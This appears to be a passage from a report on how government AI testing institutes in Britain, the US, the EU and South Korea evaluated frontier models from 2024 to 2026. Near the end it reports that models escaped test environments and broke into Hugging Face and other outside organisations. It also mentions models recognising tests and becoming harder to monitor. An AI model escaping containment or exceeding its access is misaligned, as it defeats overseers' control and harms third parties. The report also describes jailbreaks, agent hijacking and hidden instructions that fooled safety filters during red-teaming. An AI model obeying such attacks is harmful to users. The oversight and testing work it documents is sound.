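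US AISI used public techniques to get past the safeguards and make the model answer most of the harmful requests. UK AISI could also routinely get past them. Some attacks built for the June version worked unchanged on the new one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that earlier research found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, so Anthropic was not necessarily unusually careless. The test results show that in 2024 the public was protected largely because the models were not yet very capable.

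### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, and they did not assess its safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with US AISI's hacking tests by reading transcripts and judging how realistic the tasks were. A company testing alone could not easily have arranged this help.

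The early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers. The testers rewrote prompts and added ways to recover from errors, ran the full set of tests, fixed the remaining faults they found and ran everything again. Even so, o1 completed only 24% of attempts at a set of tasks with unreliable tools, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The gap may reflect a real loss of ability, but faults in the early version are a more likely cause. Those faults probably also explain part of its low score in software engineering.

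Its clearest advance was in the American hacking challenges, where it solved every challenge that any rival solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. Its ten-point lead is more convincing than the standard error of about eight points on each score suggests, because all the models attempted the same challenges and can be compared on each one. The standard error reflects how much a score might change with a different set of challenges. None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

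In the British results, by contrast, o1 scored lower than Claude at both levels, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. Scores based on a few tasks can also be unstable. The same Claude model scored 36% on the apprentice tasks in the October exercise and 46% in the December one. The number of apprentice tasks had changed from 14 to 13, and with so few, one extra success adds more than seven points.

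In biology, o1 matched human experts on cloning procedures only when US AISI asked it each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The institute did not do this for the 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences because of the cost. Both institutes spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, and they warned that a determined user with a larger budget might get better results.

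### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task ten times and succeeds every time. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would solve over a very long series of attempts, could still be below 100%. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*<sup>10</sup>. The usual approach is to find the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

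*p*<sup>10</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.74

The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least about 74%. The same reasoning applies to ten failures. The chance of failing all ten attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.26, so a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Those ten failures are the greater worry in a safety test, because it is easy to conclude from them that the model cannot do the task. The table shows how many failures in a row are needed to support a stronger claim, and what that would mean for a set of 47 tasks like UK AISI's.

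| Attempts per task, all failures | True success rate could be as high as | Attempts for 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 47 |
| 10 | 26% | 470 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,410 |
| 100 | 3% | 4,700 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,053 |

In the o1 test, o1 failed one of the easier British tasks ten times out of ten, while both versions of Claude succeeded once in ten. This is poor evidence of any difference between them, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). o1 also succeeded only once in ten attempts on one of the three cryptography challenges that no other tested model solved. If the institute had stopped after a single attempt, it would probably have recorded that challenge as beyond the model.

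Low success rates matter because attackers are not limited to ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 3% on a task would fail all ten of a tester's attempts about 74% of the time, but an attacker who used it 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts might alert the defenders, but many steps in an attack, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws, give no warning.

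Computers can run many attempts at once, so a short testing window limits people's time more than the number of attempts. Before the developer's launch date, somebody has to read transcripts, work out why the model failed, repair the set-up and rerun the test. With two weeks, a sensible plan is to run every task about ten times, then focus on the failures that would be most dangerous if the model could in fact do the task. Testers can run those tasks hundreds of times, or give the model a hint and see how close it comes.

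More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The calculation applies to one task with one set of tools, and it assumes that the model is trying as it would in real use. That assumption has become less certain with later models that can recognise a test. Repetition also cannot correct a fault that affects every attempt. The tasks with unreliable tools, on which o1 did so badly, were the largest set in the British tests, with 10,000 attempts. They gave a precise figure for the early version, but could not show how well o1 would have done with its faults repaired.

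## 2025: from safety to security

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but both institutes kept testing whether frontier models could help with weapons and hacking. UK AISI added work on crime and dropped its work on bias. The American centre, now CAISI, began measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Both institutes also began working with developers for months at a time. Those developers reported making fixes, whereas the tests published in 2024 included no reports of fixes.

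### Britain adds crime and drops bias

Peter Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Most of the testing did stay the same, as the institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks.

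The press release did not mention the danger that a model might escape human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month, ministers had announced that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose. The team's work differs from most of the institute's testing because the harm is already happening, and early access to the next frontier model does little to stop someone who already has a specialised tool.

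Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute can test open models without the developer's agreement.

The institute's remit no longer included bias and freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with them through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI.

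### New instructions for the American centre

Howard Lutnick's language was much more hostile to the old institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes him as saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick's statement was also an odd description of US AISI, which could not limit anybody because it had only voluntary agreements and guidance.

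The department gave CAISI these instructions:

- Act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.
- Write guidelines on AI security with the rest of NIST, and help companies develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers to national security.
- Compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track the use of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in it.
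- Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad, chiefly against foreign regulation.

CAISI continued US AISI's work on guidelines, voluntary agreements and weapons tests. Its largest new task was the comparison with adversaries. The department also told CAISI to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks", and gave hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples did not include loss of human control, which a strict reading of "demonstrable" could exclude because clear evidence of that risk might come too late to be useful.

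Seven weeks later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI many more jobs. The White House justified testing American models on the grounds that they are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. It put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models with their developers for national security risks, and of checking foreign models used in American infrastructure for security holes. CAISI would also study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate.

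Other tasks focused more on building the government's own skills. CAISI was to help federal agencies test AI themselves, hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, and recruit leading researchers. It would also work on standards for high-security data centres, help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and join a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Congress had allowed CAISI at most $10 million in 2024, a small budget for so many tasks.

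In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) wrote that he was "particularly excited" about the section on national security tests, but that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

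### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
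| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents by malicious instructions | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to obey them than American frontier models |
| Openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94%, the American models 8% |
| False or misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones |

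In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software. Hijacking matters to a company that wants to build a product on DeepSeek because its customers would be exposed. The jailbreak figure is less informative about determined criminals, who can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals.

### How CAISI measures a gap in months

By May 2026 CAISI could express the Chinese lag as a length of time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school testing, where statisticians estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance of success is

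*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*δ* − *θ*</sup>)

CAISI uses all the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, giving equal weight to five subjects. A model has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14 (10<sup>460/400</sup>), so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. To express the lag in months, CAISI finds the earlier American model with a similar score, in this case GPT-5.

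DeepSeek's own figures, by contrast, put V4 level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Test | Available to the public? | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
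| PortBench (software) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46 | 63 | 79 |

Unpublished tests are a useful check, because a model may have been trained on the public ones. But the hacking test is public and still shows a wide gap between the models. The science and mathematics tests were probably just too easy to separate them, since all three scored at least 90%.

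The lag also depends on the subject. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model to be about as good overall as an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one released only four months earlier. This is consistent with UK AISI's separate estimate of four to seven months for hacking. A minister worried about cyberattacks should therefore plan for a lag of four months.

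The two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together and published their results within a week of its release in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The range had no active defenders, so even a complete success shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network.

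The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which are on when the public uses those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

### Was the DeepSeek report propaganda?

The first report's harshest critic was Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argued that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware, had used secret tests that nobody could repeat, and had failed to compare DeepSeek with other open models. He also thought the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer, which sends nothing.

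Some of this criticism is wrong, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight, though CAISI did leave out others such as Meta's Llama. CAISI also addressed part of the complaint about secret tests in later reports. It chose its set of tests before it saw DeepSeek V4's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders still cannot check the results on the unpublished tests, because the questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data.

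Hartford's complaint about political bias is stronger. CAISI tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's narratives but not whether American models favoured their own government's. The Action Plan's request had covered only China. Lutnick's announcement also gives some support to Hartford's suspicion of the motive. In it, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was far more careful. It said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the report did not assert any model's "superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations.

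CAISI has occasionally summarised a model's results less favourably than its data would suggest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Yet Kimi scored 50.5% on one of the two hacking tests, against 36.7% for DeepSeek, and beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. In the same evaluation's censorship test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the problem.

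Still, CAISI's numbers deserve more trust than the press statements around them, because an office that only wanted to belittle Chinese AI would hardly have published some of the later findings. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt when testing GLM-5.2 in mathematics, where the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

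### Finding and fixing flaws with OpenAI and Anthropic

In the same month as the DeepSeek report, OpenAI and Anthropic described what the two institutes had found in the companies' products. One of these was ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the agent was built, and attacked it after its release in July. CAISI found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where that person had logged in.

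At first CAISI thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Finding the attack took skills in both software security and AI, so a team with only one of these might not have found it.

UK AISI worked on a different problem, which was whether people could get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its access went well beyond what testers had in 2024:

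- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations
- the option to switch off individual protections, so that testers could attack one layer at a time.

The work ran from May through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Some flaws were universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Others were faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass without triggering any check. OpenAI changed some of its software, corrected the way it enforced its rules and retrained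 some filters.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's filters, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and could see the scores the filters gave each message. They found ways to mislead the filters with hidden instructions and to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of these flaws directly, but one jailbreak exposed a deeper weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards rather than block only that attack. Anthropic did not say how long any of these repairs took, and rebuilding a filter is a larger job than patching a software flaw, so OpenAI's one-day fix should not be taken as typical.

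These accounts are better evidence for the value of government testing than the 2024 reports, because they describe repairs as well as flaws. But the companies wrote them and chose what to disclose. OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but testers could still find universal jailbreaks at the end. Finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Those warnings would probably have got an ordinary user banned, but bans were switched off for the testers.

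### Research partnerships

On 11 December 2025, UK AISI extended this closer way of working to research by signing an agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it had tested since 2023. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that DeepMind would share models, data and ideas, and that the two would publish together.

One subject of the partnership is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to see how it reached the answer. The partners will also study AI's effect on the economy by simulating real work tasks and having experts score them. DeepMind listed a third subject, models that follow instructions correctly but act against the user's wellbeing. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names only the first two among its "initial" subjects. Research on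 the third would restore some of the attention to social harm that the institute's new name seemed to leave out.

The interests of institutes and developers are more closely aligned in joint research than in testing. Institutes usually test a particular model for dangers just before its launch, when the developer hopes for a good result. A research project, such as a study of whether monitors can rely on models' written reasoning, isn't tied to a launch. Both sides benefit from a clear answer, and they can publish it without revealing how to attack a product. Research can also improve later tests, but it cannot replace them, and an institute may find it awkward to criticise a company with which it is writing papers.

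The agreement formed part of a wider deal between DeepMind and the institute's parent department. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It also covers a possible version of Google's Gemini for government departments and another based on England's school curriculum.

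UK AISI also has an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings and work on good testing practice. Its later partnership with Microsoft covers research and testing methods.

### What the new names gained and lost

The best argument for the change in America is that the institute survived. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and a body with "safety" in its name was an obvious target. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the same core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Nobody can prove that the new name saved the institute, but it kept its agreements with developers and gained a place in the president's main AI policy.

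A narrower remit also suits a small staff. UK AISI had few people who could test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, while many other organisations study bias. Kyle argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

However, UK AISI was the body with early access to frontier models, so by moving bias to another team the government probably lost its best chance of finding biased behaviour before release. The institute went on studying emotional dependence and manipulation, so eWeek's description of the change as a "significant departure" from its original aim of exploring all the risks, including social harms, is fair about bias but too sweeping overall.

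AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that weaknesses in these models could threaten national security. The government had described the laboratory's role as assessing risks, which is different from putting models into weapons. But the warning about weaknesses was sound, as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent showed five months later.

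"Security" also means different things to different officials. The Congressional Research Service describes the American shift as a move from aligning AI with human values to protecting it from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Kyle uses the word more broadly, to include danger from the models themselves.

The most serious objection is that the institutes are too close to industry. On the day of the British renaming, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and Meyer (2025) reported both in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The department that signed it later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, while its institute was testing Anthropic's models. The DeepMind memorandum at least states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for government contracts. In America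 the conflict is in CAISI's remit itself, because Lutnick asked it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation.

Nothing in the public record shows that either institute softened a finding to please a company. But the 2025 cases were relatively easy, because the developers wanted the flaws fixed and could publicize the fixes as a success. No published account describes a developer refusing to fix a serious flaw before a launch.

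## 2025 to 2026: the European AI Office gets legal powers

A developer can legally ignore a warning from UK AISI or CAISI, but ignoring one in the European Union may break the law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its European AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers, fine them, examine their models and have those models withdrawn from the European market. In the first four months, the Office sent several rounds of questions but did not publicly use its power to test a model.

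### Which models the law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly foundation models. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

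Systemic risk means a danger that comes with the most capable models and could harm public health, safety or society across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it is just over the threshold. With half the text it would be under.

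This figure is useful mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a capable model with less computing. The European Commission can therefore change the threshold, or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its test results, number of users or access to tools.

Article 55 gives four further duties to developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft. They do not need permission to release it. The Act does not cover military uses.

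### The powers in order

An investigation can start with a warning from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission decides whether to act. Press reports of the Office's first inquiries do not mention an alert.

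Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the other two, since the Office needs reliable information about a model to judge whether the developer has met its duties. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

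*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the Office the power closest to the work of the British and American institutes. After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Office may evaluate a model for either of two reasons. It can check whether the developer has obeyed the law, but only if the documents did not settle the matter. It can also investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that the documents fell short. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing.

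Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If, during talks with the Office, the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

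The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A code of practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, provides more. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and requires every signatory to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

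A signatory writes a safety framework setting out in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. Before each release, it prepares a report for the AI Office on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. This goes further than the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to consider outside tests "as appropriate". But the signatory still chooses the evaluators, who need not work for a government.

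OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing is voluntary, and the law applies equally to companies that refuse. A signatory can point to the code to show that it has met its duties, whereas Meta has to show this some other way. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission said companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

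### One model from plan to penalty

Suppose an American company that has signed the code plans to train the model in the example above, with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

| Date | Event | Source of the duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company approves the training run and so knows the model will cross the threshold | Article 51 |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission | Article 52: two weeks |
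| 12 April | Last day to complete a safety framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
| June to August | The company and outside evaluators test the model | Article 55 and the code |
| 1 September | The company releases the model in the EU and gives the Office its risk report | Code; no approval needed |
| 4 October | The company learns that an agent running on the model has broken into a hospital's network | – |
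| 9 October | Last day for a first report of the incident | Code: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 20 October | The Office asks for the company's test records by 10 November | Article 91 |
| December | The records are incomplete, so the Office asks for access to the model | Article 92 |
| February 2028 | The Office's tests show that the safeguards are weak, and the Commission asks for better ones | Article 93 |

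The dates after 9 October are guesses, because the Act lets the Commission set each deadline. In this example, government testers first get a legal right to use the model three months after its public release, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have often tested models before release, by agreement. However, the Office learns of the model in March, and the company is free to offer it early access.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

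### A punctual start with a small staff

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule and announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

The timetable had been in some doubt because the EU was amending the Act until July 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. According to Lawfare, it did not change Articles 91 to 93. The law also extended the Office's supervision beyond models to many products that developers build on their own models.

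In June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. McNeil described a new team of 38, but Politis reports that about 40 extra posts would become available during 2027, so most of that team had probably not arrived when enforcement began.

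The Office has to answer lawyers as well as test models, unlike UK AISI, which has 100 or more technical staff. It was also slow to fill important jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025, about a year after the Office was created, that the Office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become the adviser by August 2026. The Office has attracted some strong researchers, including one from Google and one from UK AISI.

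### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision had until then been "very cooperative". The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, with extra questions about Article 55 for systemic-risk models. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

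By then the Office had a more urgent problem, as OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

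Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In November it asked for more: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

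In early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. The Commission would probably cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. On that reading, a company that sells one frontier model and lets the next one escape may have failed to assess its risks properly. But if the escaped model was not yet on the market,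 the exemption seems fairly clearly to cover it. A court may have to decide, and its ruling would matter beyond these two cases because some of the worst incidents so far have happened inside developers' own test environments.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has done the testing in Europe so far, rather than the AI Office. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access through negotiation, not under Article 92. There is no public record of the Office making a formal request for access, or of a developer refusing one.

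### South Korea's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, which previously rested only on a government decision. Developers must manage the risks of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct faults, but the institute has no legal right to see their models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

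### Do legal powers secure access?

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence that the legal powers help. In the spring, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic held back Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access if it needed it once the powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, and the agency was testing it by September. That month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might keep new models from UK AISI, which had no such legal powers.

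The approaching deadline probably made a difference, but part of the delay was on the European side, where officials still had to arrange a secure way to use the model, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains. ENISA did not get the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

European law also does not bind the American government. On 12 June, access to the Anthropic models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was suspended on US national security grounds. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes this as a "kill switch" becoming real. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but a company under orders from Washington might well accept the fine rather than defy those orders.

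The AI Office's legal powers have not so far ended informal cooperation in Europe. Developers that had talked to the Commission beforehand were spared the August requests, which gives others a reason to talk. It may also help that ENISA does the testing and the AI Office does the enforcing, though nobody seems to have planned this division. The usual argument against compulsion is that developers will tell a regulator as little as they can, and it has some merit. In 2025 OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week and showed it unfinished safeguards, and it is hard to imagine a company being so open with an office that can fine it hundreds of millions of euros.

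The claim that a regulator cannot attract experts is weaker, because the Office's vacancies show that it hires slowly, but not that its legal powers deter experts.

Even full access would leave the Office dependent on developers' judgement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and need not report these as choices they made. For instance, two companies could both report that a model failed a hacking task, even though one stopped after ten attempts and the other after 300. She proposes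 a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary would go further and put EU safety teams inside the companies, although Articles 91 to 93 do not plainly provide for that.

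## 2026: the United States expands testing and stops publishing

In 2026, the US government gained early access to more developers' models but told the public less about what it found. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, the leading role in judging how well frontier models can hack, and officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. In September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which they mainly promised to check themselves. All these arrangements were voluntary for the companies.

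### The May agreements

CAISI announced the agreements on 5 May under a new director, Chris Fall. In April the administration had removed his predecessor, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic.

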